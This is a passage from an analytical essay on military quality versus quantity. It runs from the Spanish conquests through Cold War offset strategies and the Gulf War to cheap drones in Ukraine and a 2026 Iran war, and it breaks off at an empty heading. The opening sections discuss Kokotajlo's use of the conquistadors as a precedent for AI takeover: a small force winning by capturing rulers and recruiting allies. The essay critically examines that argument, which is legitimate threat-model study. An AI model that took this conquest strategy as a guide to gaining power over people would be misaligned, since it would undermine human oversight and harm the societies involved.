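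The first difficulty is that the Spaniards did most of their fighting alongside much larger local armies. By Kokotajlo's own figures, Cortés made the final attack on Tenochtitlan with about 1,000 Spaniards and 80,000 to 200,000 allies, against 80,000 to 300,000 Aztec warriors, so his side may not have been outnumbered. Restall, in *Seven Myths of the Spanish Conquest*, argues that local people saw the conquest as a civil war in which the Spaniards played an important but secondary part.

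Under MacKay's formula for mixed forces, 1,000 Spaniards fighting alongside 100,000 allies, each Spaniard worth ten local warriors, would have raised the army's strength by only about 11%. Each would have had to be worth about a hundred warriors to double it. The formula leaves out some of what the Spaniards contributed, such as the 13 boats with which they controlled the lake around the city. Their steel swords were very effective in close combat, and an extract on the blog Far Outliers (2012) rates the sword above a horse, a gun and a fighting dog put together. But when the Aztecs trapped Cortés in the city in the summer of 1520, before he had raised his large coalition, he lost at least 800 Spaniards in one night.

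Kokotajlo accepts that the allies were essential and builds them into his argument. In a later talk, *Lessons on AI Takeover from the conquistadors*, he describes conquest as a diplomatic process in which each victory brings allies for the next fight. The conqueror does not have to beat everyone at once, only to look like a better leader to follow than his rivals. This fits the evidence well, but it also means the precedent shows a conqueror winning by gaining numbers.

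Disease is the other main objection. According to the study guide SuperSummary, Restall explains the conquest by five factors, including epidemics, which he lists first, and divisions among native peoples. Matthew Barnett, one of Kokotajlo's critics, argued that smallpox destroyed the Aztec and Inca chains of command, so that the Spaniards attacked societies already in collapse. Kokotajlo first responded by limiting his claim to "times of chaos & disruption", but withdrew the limit after reading several histories. He points out that smallpox reached the Aztecs only after Cortés had taken their emperor hostage and fled the city, and that it killed Cortés's allies as well. He argues that even if it had killed nine tenths of the population, the survivors would still have vastly outnumbered the Spaniards.

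The deaths of leaders make it doubtful that a society's power falls in proportion to its population, as the last point assumes. In 1520 smallpox killed Cuitláhuac, the emperor who had just driven the Spaniards out of Tenochtitlan. In Peru an epidemic had killed the ruler and his heir before Pizarro arrived, and two surviving brothers fought a civil war over the succession. Pizarro reached the winner, Atahualpa, just as the war ended. He took Atahualpa hostage, ruled through him, and found allies among the defeated side. Disease therefore mattered in Peru partly because it caused the divisions that Pizarro exploited. Because the Spaniards were mostly immune, they could also keep their own leaders while local rulers died.

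Afonso's campaign avoids this problem because he had no help from disease. But he took ports instead of conquering empires, and he had better ships for this. Tangredi counts the Portuguese in the Indian Ocean among his three cases of superior technology beating a larger fleet. Afonso's campaign is good evidence that a small force can control trade across a large region, but weaker evidence that it can rule the region.

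Kokotajlo's choice of cases also makes conquest look easier than it was. When asked about failures, he mentioned perhaps half a dozen to a dozen expeditions that wandered the Americas and starved. Other Spaniards failed because they could not defeat the people they fought. The last independent Maya kingdom held out until 1697, and the Mapuche of southern Chile kept Spain out of most of their land throughout the colonial period. The Mapuche had no emperor to capture and no subject cities for Spain to recruit as allies. The Incas also learned to fight the Spaniards more effectively. Manco Inca, whom the Spaniards had installed as a puppet ruler, rebelled in 1536 and wiped out four columns of reinforcements, though he failed to retake the capital, Cuzco.

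The conquests support Kokotajlo's narrower claim that a small group can take over a large society without overwhelming technology, but they do not show that a modest lead is usually enough. Cortés and Pizarro both had the advantage of finding rulers they could capture and large groups who wanted those rulers gone.

### When a lead in quality was enough

A better force won quickly when it could reach something that its opponent needed and could not replace in time. In 1967 Israel destroyed Egypt's aircraft on their runways. In 1940 Germany cut off the Allied armies in Belgium from the rest of France, and in Peru the Spanish captured the Inca emperor. In 1941 Germany destroyed whole Soviet armies but found nothing comparable within reach, so the same superiority in skill that had defeated France in six weeks failed to defeat the Soviet Union in four years.

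The better weapons also had to be in action together. Under the square law, an air force that gets only a tenth of its aircraft into a battle has a hundredth of the strength it would have with all of them, and a ninefold advantage in lethality falls far short of making up for that. So fuel, spare engines and trained crews mattered more to the Me 262 than speed. Kitchener had nearly all his firepower in place when the attack came at Omdurman because he had spent two years building the railway that supplied it.

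When one side could not hit back, as at Omdurman and in the Bekaa Valley, having more forces mostly added to its losses. The stronger side's advantage depended on the conditions of the battle as well as on the weapons. The Mahdists did much better in rough ground and close combat, and an opponent who survived the first defeat could learn to fight in conditions that suited it. The Egyptians adapted within six years and the Incas within four.

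Where the first attack did not settle the war, the side with more industry could usually copy the better weapon, counter it, or absorb the losses. It could also survive its own mistakes, while a smaller side that relied on quality had to be right nearly every time. Harrison compares the failed Allied landing at Gallipoli, in Turkey, in 1915, which the Allies could withstand, with the defeat at Stalingrad, which Germany could not.

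## How precision weapons replaced mass in the Cold War and after

After 1945 the United States had the world's largest economy, but the Soviet Union kept the larger army in Europe. Judging by the world wars, the Americans and their allies had the industry to match that army. Instead they looked for weapons that would make Soviet numbers matter less, a plan known as an offset strategy. Robert Martinage, a defense analyst, told Small Wars Journal that the United States did this at least twice, in the 1950s and the 1970s, to cancel the Warsaw Pact's numerical advantage.

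### Two offset strategies

The offset strategy of the 1950s relied on nuclear weapons. In 1952 NATO's members set a goal of 96 divisions, then decided they could not afford them. Dwight Eisenhower, elected president that November, wanted a defense the country could pay for over "the long haul", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The "New Look"*. His government cut the army from about 1.5 million soldiers to under 900,000 and, according to an official history by the Joint Chiefs of Staff, emphasized nuclear retaliation. Nuclear weapons suited this strategy because an attacker who massed troops for a breakthrough, as the Soviets had in 1944, would have risked losing most of his force to a few bombs.

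This threat became less believable as the Soviet Union built its own nuclear arsenal, because the Soviets could have destroyed American cities in response. CSBA, an American defense research institute, traces the strategy of the 1970s to Soviet nuclear parity combined with the Warsaw Pact's larger forces. NATO needed a non-nuclear way to stop a large army.

Harold Brown, defense secretary from 1977 to 1981, promoted what became known as the second offset. As Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Second Offset* explains, the United States could not afford to match the Soviets tank for tank, so it would field less equipment of much higher quality. The strategy's main elements were new sensors, digital electronics, stealth aircraft that radar could hardly detect, and precision-guided weapons. The Assault Breaker program tried to combine several of these. Airborne radar would find Soviet tanks far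 behind the front, and missiles would scatter small guided weapons over them. According to War on the Rocks' *The Cold War Offset Strategy*, the main targets were the later Soviet echelons. The United States took most of twenty years to turn such ideas into working equipment, and by then the Cold War was over.

### Why accuracy replaces numbers

Suppose one bomb hits its target with probability p. It misses with probability 1 − p, and n bombs all miss with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, provided that each miss is independent of the others. For a 90% chance of at least one hit, the attacker has to bring that figure down to 0.1, which takes

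n = ln(0.1) / ln(1 − p)

bombs, rounded up. When p is small, n is close to 2.3/p.

*Stealth and Scale* (Horowitz and Schwartz, 2024) reports that less than 20% of bombs in the Second World War fell within 1,000 feet of their targets. A circle of that radius covers about 3.1 million square feet. If a fifth of the bombs had fallen evenly across it, each bomb dropped would have had about a 0.04% chance of hitting a 60-by-100-foot building. The attacker would have needed about 6,000 bombs, or 600 aircraft carrying ten each.

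In the 1991 Gulf War, the F-117 stealth aircraft dropped guided bombs that steered toward a spot of laser light on the target. *Operation Desert Storm* (1997), a review by the General Accounting Office, the audit agency of the US Congress, puts the chance that a planned F-117 strike hit its target at between 41 and 60%, including strikes in which the aircraft never released a bomb. At those rates, three to five planned strikes would give a 90% chance of at least one hit.

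| Chance that one bomb hits | Bombs needed for a 90% chance of a hit |
|---|---|
| 0.04% | about 6,000 |
| 1% | 230 |
| 10% | 22 |
| 41% | 5 |
| 60% | 3 |
| 80% | 2 |
| 90% | 1 |

Accuracy matters so much because bombs scatter over an area. Halving the typical miss distance concentrates them in a quarter of the area, so the attacker needs only about a quarter as many to hit a small target. Adding explosive is much less efficient, because doubling the distance at which a blast destroys something takes about eight times as much. Nuclear weapons had made up for poor aim with enormous power, but a guided bomb could destroy its target with an ordinary warhead.

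American aircraft flew more than 800 sorties against the Thanh Hoa bridge in North Vietnam between 1965 and 1968 and never put it out of use for long. In May 1972, a single raid with laser-guided bombs knocked down one of its spans.

Guided bombs were not always cheaper, however. In 1991 an unguided bomb cost $649 on average and a laser-guided one about $30,000. Three guided bombs therefore cost as much as 140 unguided ones, which would give the same 90% chance of a hit if each had about a 1.6% chance of hitting. At Second World War accuracy, guided bombs would have been far cheaper, since 6,000 unguided ones would have cost $3.9 million. But GAO reports that, for a small sample of Iraqi bridges, attackers needed many more unguided bombs than guided ones and still spent less on them. These prices leave out the aircraft, fuel and crews needed to deliver the extra bombs.

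The formula also fails when misses are not independent. If the crew aims at the wrong building or clouds block the laser, every bomb is likely to miss.

### The Gulf War of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990. The United States and 38 other countries had nearly six months to assemble their forces and began bombing on January 17, 1991. American crews flew more than 85% of the sorties, according to War on the Rocks. After 38 days of bombing, the coalition's ground forces drove the Iraqi army out of Kuwait in 100 hours.

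Biddle (1996) writes in *Victory Misunderstood* that 795,000 coalition troops defeated an army of hundreds of thousands with only 240 dead. That is fewer than one in 3,000, less than a tenth of the Israeli loss rate in 1967. Even the most accurate published forecast had predicted three times as many casualties. The coalition was the larger side in the theater, so its low losses needed explaining more than its victory did.

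Guided weapons were a small share of the weapons American aircraft and ships used, though many people gave them credit. The prices in GAO's table are averages in 1990 dollars.

| American weapon | Number used | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Unguided bomb with a single warhead | 152,295 | $649 |
| Unguided cluster bomb | 57,421 | $5,719 |
| Laser-guided bomb | 9,271 | $30,421 |
| Maverick guided missile | 5,255 | $102,187 |
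| Tomahawk cruise missile | 297 | about $2.9 million |

Guided weapons made up about 8% of the munitions used and 84% of the cost. The campaign also depended on dropping a large tonnage of bombs. On an average day, the Americans dropped 85% as much as they had on Germany and Japan in the Second World War.

GAO found that the Defense Department and manufacturers had overstated how well the new weapons performed. The department had reported that 80% of F-117 bombs hit, but about a third of those reported hits had no supporting evidence or conflicted with other data. The maker of one laser-guidance system advertised "one target, one bomb", but in a sample of 20 targets, every aiming point received at least two bombs and the average was four. Some of the shortfall arose because, after the first days, most aircraft stayed at medium or high altitude to reduce the danger to pilots from Iraqi guns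 and small missiles. The number of aircraft lost or damaged fell from 6.2 a day to about 1.5, but unguided bombs became less accurate, and crews using guided bombs had more trouble seeing targets through cloud and smoke.

GAO also found no clear link between an aircraft's price and its performance. For $1 billion, the United States could buy nine F-117s or 85 of the simpler A-10 attack aircraft. At the rates flown in the war, the F-117s would have made fewer than seven sorties a day and the A-10s 119. No F-117 was lost or damaged, but neither was any A-10 that flew at night.

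*GAO Launches a Dud*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, said it was hard to imagine worse military advice than GAO's. It objected to the impression that stealth aircraft and guided weapons had done no better than older, cheaper ones. GAO's data were too weak to show that the old and new systems were equally effective. Intelligence analysts had assessed damage at only 357 of the 862 strategic targets in the data, and several types of aircraft had often bombed the same target. GAO accepted that small targets required fewer guided bombs than unguided ones. It made a stronger case against how the weapons were advertised than against the weapons themselves.

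### The Battle of 73 Easting

The most detailed evidence on how technology and skill combined comes from the Battle of 73 Easting, a tank battle on February 26. An American armored cavalry regiment, scouting ahead of the main force in a sandstorm, ran into a brigade of the Republican Guard, Iraq's best troops. One of the regiment's units, with nine M1 tanks and 12 Bradley armored vehicles, destroyed 37 Iraqi tanks and 32 other armored vehicles in about 40 minutes. The Iraqis lost 113 armored vehicles in the whole battle. The regiment lost one Bradley to Iraqi fire and one vehicle to friendly fire.

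Biddle notes that the Iraqis kept firing as the Americans drove through their positions, and counterattacked after dark. Bombing had destroyed less than 24% of the Republican Guard's tanks before the ground attack.

Biddle instead points to an interaction between American technology and Iraqi mistakes in using their forces. The Iraqis had piled sand around their tanks instead of digging them in. The mounds could not stop a tank shell, but on a flat desert they gave away each position from thousands of meters. The M1's thermal sights, which detect heat, could then find the tanks through the sandstorm long before their crews could see the Americans. The Iraqi scouts also failed to warn the brigade. After weeks of air attack, many crews no longer stayed in their tanks, and some ran to air raid shelters when the first shells landed.

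To test the idea, analysts simulated the battle on a computer, which let them correct the Iraqi errors or remove American advantages. The American force had 68 armored vehicles.

| Iraqi errors | American advantages | American vehicles lost |
|---|---|---|
| Poor positions, no warning | Thermal sights, control of the air | 2 |
| No warning | Thermal sights, control of the air | 5 |
| Poor positions | Thermal sights, control of the air | about 2 |
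| None | Thermal sights, control of the air | almost 50 |
| Poor positions, no warning | Control of the air | 16 |
| Poor positions | Control of the air | 39 |
| Poor positions, no warning | None | 40 |

With both Iraqi errors corrected, American losses rose from two vehicles to almost 50, and Iraqi losses fell from 86 to about 30. If the Iraqis made just one of the errors, the Americans still won with few losses, provided they had all their technology. Keeping losses low also required the Americans to fight well. When the simulated regiment arrived strung out instead of in a tight formation, it lost more than 25 vehicles even though the Iraqis made both errors.

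Biddle concludes that new technology had made mistakes more damaging but had not made a skilled opponent easy to beat. The results support the first claim better than the second. None of these cases took away the Americans' technology while the Iraqis made no errors, so the simulation does not show how much advanced weapons help against a skilled defender. The error-free Iraqis were also unusually good, because the program gave them American-level skill in everything else.

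In *Commentary on "Victory Misunderstood"*, Biddle (1997) answered three replies that disputed the argument. Daryl Press held that either superior skill or superior technology would have been enough by itself. At Burqan, American marines with older equipment had beaten off an Iraqi attack without loss. At Wadi al-Batin, according to Press, Iraqi shells hit M1 tanks at close range and could not penetrate them. Biddle responded that the marines at Burqan were mostly defending, which is easier than attacking prepared positions. He added that at Wadi al-Batin, at least 76 Iraqi tanks scored no more than about 11 hits but still knocked out four M1s.

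Press and Biddle were partly answering different questions. Press may well be right that either advantage would have brought victory, but Biddle was trying to explain why the winning side's losses were so low.

The other critics gave more credit to air power. Thomas Keaney stressed its effect on the ground war. Thomas Mahnken and Barry Watts argued that bombing had blinded and pinned down the Iraqi army before the ground attack and had given the coalition a far better picture of the battlefield. Biddle points out that roughly five Iraqi divisions still moved into the coalition's path after the ground attack began. The Iraqi army had also fought badly in its war with Iran in the 1980s, when it faced no serious air threat, so bombing cannot have caused all of its errors.

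### How rivals responded

Few countries copied precision strike, although countries usually copy a weapon that wins a war so decisively. It requires satellites or aircraft to find targets, aircraft or ships to carry the weapons, and people trained to make them work together. CSBA's *The Globalization of Precision Strike* reports that two decades after the war, the United States was still the only country able to carry out such strikes in distant regions.

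Horowitz and Schwartz (2025), in *To compete or strategically retreat?*, tested whether the size of the American lead itself discouraged other countries from competing. They scored countries from 1980 to 2017 on eight capabilities, including guided weapons, satellites and submarines. Countries with moderately capable rivals scored more than twice as high as those with very weak or very advanced rivals. A government facing a weak rival has little need to compete, and one facing a very advanced rival may decide it cannot catch up.

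Such governments looked for other methods. Mohammad Ali Jafari, who commanded Iran's Revolutionary Guards from 2007 to 2019, said that Iran relied on asymmetric warfare because it was still behind in technology. Horowitz and Schwartz see this as a benefit of the American choice of quality, which probably discouraged some rivals from competing directly. But many of the countries that faced the United States were poor or under sanctions, and might not have built comparable forces anyway. The American lead also did not discourage China, whose advanced weapons Horowitz and Schwartz judged to be as good as American ones in many areas by 2024. A lead in quality can thus push weaker rivals toward methods it was not designed to defeat, while a rival with enough industry can catch up.

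### Fewer and more expensive weapons

In 1979 Norman Augustine, a Defense Department official, found that the price of a new fighter had risen about tenfold every twenty years since 1910, or 12% a year. He joked that by 2054 the whole defense budget would buy one aircraft, which the air force and navy would have to share. *Updating Augustine's Law*, published by the American think tank CSIS, found that prices had kept climbing. The F-35 cost an average of $140 million when it entered service with the US Air Force in 2016, and the air force secretary later estimated $300 million for its planned successor. The United States planned to buy 86 fighters in fiscal year 2025, 72% fewer than in 1985.

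These prices include inflation. At 3% a year, prices would rise about 1.8-fold in twenty years, so a tenfold increase would be about 5.5-fold in real terms. If an opponent spent the same money on aircraft of the previous generation, each new aircraft would have to be about 30 times as effective as an old one to break even under the square law. RAND's researchers consider a ninefold advantage a likely maximum. The thirtyfold requirement is too high for attacks on ground targets, where guided bombs let one aircraft do work that once took hundreds. But each aircraft lost still takes away a larger share of a small fleet's strength.

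High performance does not fully explain the price increase. CSIS notes that cars and computer chips improved enormously with almost no growth in price. It partly blames mergers among defense companies and contracts that repay whatever a company spends.

Guided weapons became scarce for the same reason. In 1991 commanders told some pilots to save them for tanks, artillery and other valuable targets. The coalition fired no Tomahawks after February 1, either because they cost too much for their small warheads or because televised daylight strikes on Baghdad had become a political problem. Twenty years later, NATO's European members began to run short of guided bombs within about a month of attacking Libya, whose army was much weaker than Iraq's had been.

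Stocks of precision weapons can run down quickly. The United States used more than 200 guided bombs a day in the 1991 Gulf War. Horowitz and Schwartz put the price of a modern air-launched cruise missile at up to $2 million, so $1 billion may buy as few as 500. At the 1991 rate, 500 missiles would last less than three days. A modern missile can do more than a 1991 bomb, but a country that relies on expensive weapons still needs the industrial capacity to replace them if the war does not end quickly.

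### Vietnam, Iraq and Afghanistan

Accurate weapons are of little use against an enemy that nobody can find. The chance of destroying a target is the chance of finding it multiplied by the chance of hitting it once found. If an army finds 5% of its targets, raising its hit rate from 60 to 90% only raises the share it destroys from 3 to 4.5%. Even in the open desert in 1991, the coalition hunted Iraq's mobile missile launchers for weeks without a confirmed kill, according to GAO. Insurgents who live among civilians are even harder to find.

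The United States dropped about seven million tons of bombs on Vietnam, Laos and Cambodia, roughly three times what it had dropped in the Second World War. *Strategic Coercion in Vietnam (and beyond?)* examines the two main bombing campaigns against North Vietnam. In Rolling Thunder, from 1965 to 1968, American aircraft tried to cut the flow of supplies to the South and persuade the North to give up. By one wartime estimate, the Communist forces in the South needed only about 34 tons a day from outside, roughly an eighth of what planners had allowed for one Soviet division in 1944. A few trucks could deliver that much, however many others the bombers destroyed. Linebacker, in 1972, was more effective. By then the North was invading with tanks and heavy artillery, which used far more fuel and ammunition, and the Americans had guided bombs. The invasion failed, but the North tried again after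 American forces had left, and it won the war in 1975.

Success in the 1991 Gulf War encouraged Americans to expect too much of air power. Malkasian writes in *Long-term Implications of Gulf War on US Strategy and Concepts* that they drew the same lesson from Bosnia and Kosovo later in the decade, although local ground forces had also fought in both wars. Lacquement (2020) argues in *The Gulf War 30 Years Later* that victory over Iraq made the United States overconfident and led it to neglect irregular warfare.

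In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq with a much smaller force than in 1991 and took Baghdad in three weeks. About two thirds of the bombs and missiles it used were now guided. Nearly 4,500 American soldiers had died in Iraq by the end of 2011, more than 95% of them after Baghdad fell. Insurgents avoided massing where aircraft could hit them and attacked with roadside bombs and small ambushes. Violence fell sharply after 2007, when the United States sent about 30,000 more troops and many Sunni tribes changed sides. Historians disagree about which mattered more, but neither was an improvement in weapons.

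In 2001, American aircraft and special forces helped Afghan militias overthrow the Taliban government in about two months. The Taliban returned to power in August 2021. On paper, the Afghan government had about 300,000 soldiers and police, an air force and far better equipment than the Taliban, who had perhaps 75,000 fighters. But some of the government's soldiers existed only on payrolls, and many real ones had gone without pay or supplies. Once the Americans withdrew the aircraft, contractors and intelligence that the army depended on, whole units surrendered without a fight.

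## How cheap accurate weapons brought numbers back

Insurgents in Iraq and Afghanistan could hide from American precision weapons but had nothing comparable to fire back. Such weapons soon became much cheaper and easier to build, which Horowitz and Schwartz attribute to better manufacturing, wider knowledge of guidance technology, commercial satellites, and progress in autonomy and AI. By 2024 even the Houthis, an armed movement that controls much of Yemen, were attacking merchant ships in the Red Sea with Iranian-designed drones, some of which they had built themselves.

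### Precise mass

The political scientist Michael Horowitz calls this development precise mass, meaning accurate weapons cheap enough to use in large numbers. The standard example is Iran's Shahed-136, a propeller-driven drone that flies to a chosen location and explodes. *First Ukraine, Now Iran* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2026) puts its price at $20,000 to $50,000 and its range at up to 2,000 kilometers. At $35,000 each, about 80 Shaheds cost as much as one of the Tomahawk missiles the United States fired in 1991. A Shahed carries a much smaller warhead than a Tomahawk and flies slowly enough for a machine gun to shoot it down.

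The word "drone" covers weapons that differ in price by a factor of tens of thousands.

| Type | Main use | Rough price |
|---|---|---|
| First-person-view (FPV) drone | Hitting soldiers and vehicles within about 15 miles | hundreds of dollars |
| One-way attack drone, such as the Shahed | Hitting fixed targets hundreds of miles away | $20,000 to $50,000 |
| Long-endurance drone | Surveillance, and strikes where air defenses are weak | millions of dollars |
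| Collaborative combat aircraft | Flying alongside crewed fighters | $20 million to $30 million |

The first two types are precise mass in Horowitz's sense. An army can sustain daily losses of these, but not of the other two.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is what the defender spends to stop an attack, divided by what the attacker spends on it. A Patriot interceptor, the main American missile for defending against aircraft and ballistic missiles, costs about $4 million. If the defender fires one at a $35,000 Shahed drone, the ratio is about 114 to 1.

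The attacker also has to pay for the drones that fail. If a drone costs P and the defender stops a share k of them, each hit costs the attacker, on average,

P / (1 − k).

Horowitz and Kahn write that defenders in Ukraine could often shoot down up to 80% of a drone attack. At that rate, the attacker needs five drones per hit, at a total cost of $175,000. If the defender fires one Patriot missile at each of the five, it spends $20 million and still suffers the hit. But small improvements in a good defense raise the attacker's costs sharply. Stopping 90% of the drones instead of 80% doubles the cost per hit to $350,000, and stopping 95% doubles it again.

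The ratio also depends heavily on what the defender shoots with. The table assumes one shot per drone.

| Interceptor | Price per shot | Cost-exchange ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Patriot missile | about $4 million | 114 |
| Coyote, a small American interceptor | $125,000 | 3.6 |
| Ukrainian interceptor drone | roughly $3,000 | 0.09 |

Even if only one interceptor drone in four hit its target, the defender would spend about $12,000 for each Shahed it destroyed, which is less than the Shahed cost the attacker.

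A defense can make sense even at a bad cost ratio, because the ratio leaves out the value of what the defender is protecting. Spending $4 million to save a power station or a radar worth hundreds of millions is sensible. A rich country can also accept a bad ratio against a poor one for a long time, if it can buy enough interceptors. But Horowitz and Kahn report that Lockheed Martin made only about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025. At $4 million each, they cost $2.4 billion, which is a small sum for the United States but would buy almost 70,000 Shaheds.

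Attackers do best when they surprise the defender. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled more than 100 small attack drones into Russia on trucks and launched them at bombers parked on air bases. Donilon and a co-author cite Ukrainian government sources who put the damage at about $7 billion. Even at $10,000 per drone, far more than usual, the damage would have been about 7,000 times the price of the drones. But American officials estimated that the attack hit fewer aircraft than Ukraine said, and the price of the drones doesn't include the many months of secret preparation.

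### Mass production in Ukraine

When Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine fought mainly with artillery, anti-tank missiles and infantry, but it then ran short of shells. NATO estimated in early 2024 that Russia was making about three million artillery shells a year, while the United States and Europe together could make about 1.2 million for Ukraine. Drones filled part of the gap. According to RUSI's *NATO Should Not Replace Traditional Firepower with 'Drones'* (2025), Ukraine made more than two million FPV drones and 100,000 long-range attack drones in 2024, and aimed to make 4.5 million drones of all kinds in 2025.

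Justin Bronk, an airpower researcher at the British defense institute RUSI, writes in Foreign Affairs' *America's Drone Delusion* that small drones cause up to 70% of casualties in some parts of the front. An FPV drone carries perhaps one or two kilograms of explosive and a large shell about seven, so two million drones carry less than half as much as 1.2 million shells. But an operator can steer a drone onto a single soldier or vehicle, while most shells land where nobody is.

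Drones may also make a numerical advantage compound more than it used to on land. Biddle's modern system relies on cover, but drone operators can see behind walls and into trenches, which brings the fighting closer to the square law. The effect is limited because jamming, nets and shotguns stop most drones before they reach a target.

Russia has invested heavily in long-range drones. It makes its own version of the Shahed, the Geran-2, and aimed in 2026 to build up to 1,000 a day, but it has launched far fewer. The Armed Forces of Ukraine's *Ukrainian air defence neutralised over 4,800 russian Shahed drones in October* (2026) gives a total of 6,473 Shahed-type drones for the month, or about 209 a day.

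*Drones and the Changing Character of War*, an article from the US Army War College, explains the war in Ukraine partly by the "Red Queen effect", in which each side has to keep improving to stay where it is. Ukraine's interception rates illustrate this. The last column is the average number of drones Russia had to launch for each one that got through.

| Period | Drones | Share stopped | Launched per drone getting through |
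|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Overall | 80.2% | 5 |
| March 2026 | Overall | 90% | 10 |
| October 2026 | Propeller-driven | 89% | 9 |
| October 2026 | Jet-powered | 66% | 3 |
| One week in late November 2026 | Jet-powered | 77% | 4 |

The first two rates are from Kossov (2026), *As Russia breaks air attack record, Ukraine's interception rate climbs to 90%*. Kossov reports that Ukraine's defense ministry credited the rise to new air defense systems and improvements to older ones. An important part of the defense came to be interceptor drones, which chase a Shahed and ram it or explode beside it. Russia responded with jet-powered Shaheds that many of these interceptors are too slow to catch. The October figures imply that about 60% of the drones Russia launched that month had jet engines, and Ukraine's overall interception rate fell back to 75%.

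Ukraine then began to catch up. It was using F-16 and Mirage fighters, mobile gun crews and interceptor drones against the new threat, according to Murdoch (2026), in *Ukraine intercepts nearly 60% of Russia's Geran-4 jet drones*. In the last full week of November, 255 jet drones and about 70 others got past the defenses, according to Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*.

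Russia gave up some quantity for quality by adding jet engines to its drones. In October, 34% of its jet drones got through, against 11% of the propeller-driven ones, so a jet drone was the better purchase if it cost less than about three times as much. By late November, the rates were 23% and 9%, and the threshold had fallen to about 2.6 times. These are Ukrainian figures, and a drone that escapes interception may still miss its target. But even at the lowest of these rates, dozens of Russian drones get through every week.

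### The war with Iran

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on February 28, 2026. By March 2, the United Arab Emirates alone had counted 174 ballistic missiles, eight cruise missiles and 689 drones aimed at it. Firing one interceptor at each would have taken 871, more than all the Patriot interceptors made in 2025. The drones cost Iran about $24 million, the price of six Patriot interceptors.

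Fighters, guns and cheaper missiles can stop a Shahed, so the UAE did not need a Patriot for every drone. But few weapons other than Patriots and other expensive interceptors can stop ballistic missiles. Defenders often fire two interceptors at each missile to be safe. At that rate, intercepting the 174 missiles alone would have used up more than half a year's production in three days.

Horowitz and Kahn describe Iran's strategy as trying to outlast its opponents' interceptors. Most of the drones never reached their targets, but they used up the defenders' time and ammunition, and those that got through destroyed American radars and, in one attack, killed six American service members. In Hughes's salvo model, a cheap drone uses up as much defensive capacity as an expensive missile if the defender fires the same weapon at both. Turse (2026) reports in *Iran Has Figured Out How to Overwhelm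 U.S. Air Defenses* that by July, Iran was mixing attack drones with advanced ballistic missiles while American interceptors ran short.

According to intelligence assessments cited in South China Morning Post's *How Iran used US ceasefire to replenish its depleted missile stockpiles* (2026), Iran used an eight-week truce in the spring to rebuild its missile stocks and probably added Russian-made weapons. In July the United States bombed Iran nightly for nearly two weeks. After a few days' pause, Iran fired several ballistic missiles at American forces on July 28. The Straits Times' *US military intercepts Iran missiles* (2026) reports that the US military said it had intercepted all of them.

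Even successful defense was using up the stockpile. ABC News' *US stockpile of Patriot interceptors diminished by some 65%, think tank estimates* (2026) reports the decline from the start of the war to late July. Gulf News' *Iran war has burned through 65% of US Patriot missiles, analysis says* (2026) puts the number used at about 1,500. Together the figures imply that the United States had about 2,300 interceptors before the war and about 800 left, not counting new deliveries. Replacing 1,500 would take two and a half years at the 2025 production rate, or nine months at the rate of 2,000 a year that Lockheed aims to reach by 2027.

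The shortage spread to other regions. Ukraine's president, Zelenskyy, said in March that the Middle East had used more Patriot missiles in three days than Ukraine had since 2022. In August American and NATO officials called the shortage in Europe "beyond critical", according to PBS News' *U.S. Patriot missile stocks in Europe 'beyond critical' due to Iran war* (2026). In September Watkins (2026) still warned of critical shortages unless the Pentagon moved quickly, in *Why the US needs to rebuild its missile interceptor arsenal*. By mid-November the full-scale fighting had stopped. American intelligence estimated with low confidence that Iran still had 1,500 to 2,500 missiles, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *US Intel Says Iran Still Has 2,500 Missiles* (2026).

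The popular comparison of a $35,000 drone with a $4 million Patriot explains only part of this. If most of the Patriots were used against ballistic missiles, which cost far more than Shaheds, the cost ratio was much lower than 114 to 1. The war is better evidence for the importance of industrial capacity. The United States could pay for more interceptors but could not produce them in time, much as it had the money for aircraft in 1940 but not yet the factories.

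### RAND's case for robotic aircraft

Burdette and colleagues at RAND extend the argument from expendable weapons to combat aircraft. Their example is a robotic fighter similar to the XQ-58 Valkyrie, an experimental American drone. ScienceBlog reports their estimate that the J-20, China's crewed stealth fighter, costs 4.7 times as much as the robotic fighter would. Under the square law, three robotic fighters would match one J-20 that was nine times as lethal as each of them, which the researchers treat as a likely maximum. The three would cost 64% as much as the J-20 (3 / 4.7). For equal spending to produce an even fight, the J-20 would have to be about 22 times (4.7 squared) as effective as one robotic fighter.

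In the past, the side that relied on numbers usually had to spend more overall. RAND's researchers think autonomy removes much of the extra cost. A robotic aircraft needs no cockpit or ejection seat, and its owner can store it for years like a missile and test it occasionally. It also needs no trained pilot, and Germany and Japan ran out of trained pilots before they ran out of aircraft.

The conclusion is sensitive to its assumptions.

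| Assumptions | Robotic fighters needed per better aircraft | Cost compared with the better aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| RAND's: square law, 9 to 1 lethality, 4.7 times cheaper | 3 | 64% |
| Only 3 times cheaper | 3 | 100% |
| 27 to 1 lethality | 5.2 | 111% |
| Linear law | 9 | 191% |

The 27 to 1 figure is the F-22's advantage in RAND's earlier Taiwan simulation. The linear law would apply if only a few aircraft on each side could find and fight one another at a time.

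The price may be the weakest assumption. Frank Kendall, a former US Air Force secretary, estimated that one collaborative combat aircraft would cost $25 million to $30 million, according to CSIS's *CCA Signals a New Era in AI-Driven Air Combat*. Three would cost $75 million to $90 million, which eliminates the saving over an F-35 at about $80 million. The saving would still be large compared with the planned successor to the F-22, which may cost ten times as much as one of these drones. RAND's researchers warn the Pentagon not to load every robot with the best possible equipment. If the price of their robotic fighter rose by 57%, three would cost as much as one J-20, and American fighter prices have usually risen by more than that from one generation to the next.

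The argument also assumes that all the aircraft can reach the battle and that their software can fight about as well as the price comparison requires, even when the enemy jams its communications. The same RAND study predicts that AI will help forces hide by managing large numbers of decoys and fake radio signals. Accurate weapons hit what their operators aim at, so good decoys would waste many of them. But decoys are themselves a cheap form of quantity, so this would not necessarily favor the side with fewer, better weapons.

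Osburg, Lathrop and colleagues (2026), also at RAND, suggest in *Realizing the Promise of the Drone Revolution* that cheap unmanned systems could help the United States deter or defeat an opponent with larger forces. Earlier offset strategies used quality to do this. The drone strategy works only if the United States can build cheap weapons faster than its opponent, and China has the world's largest drone industry.

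### Bronk's objection

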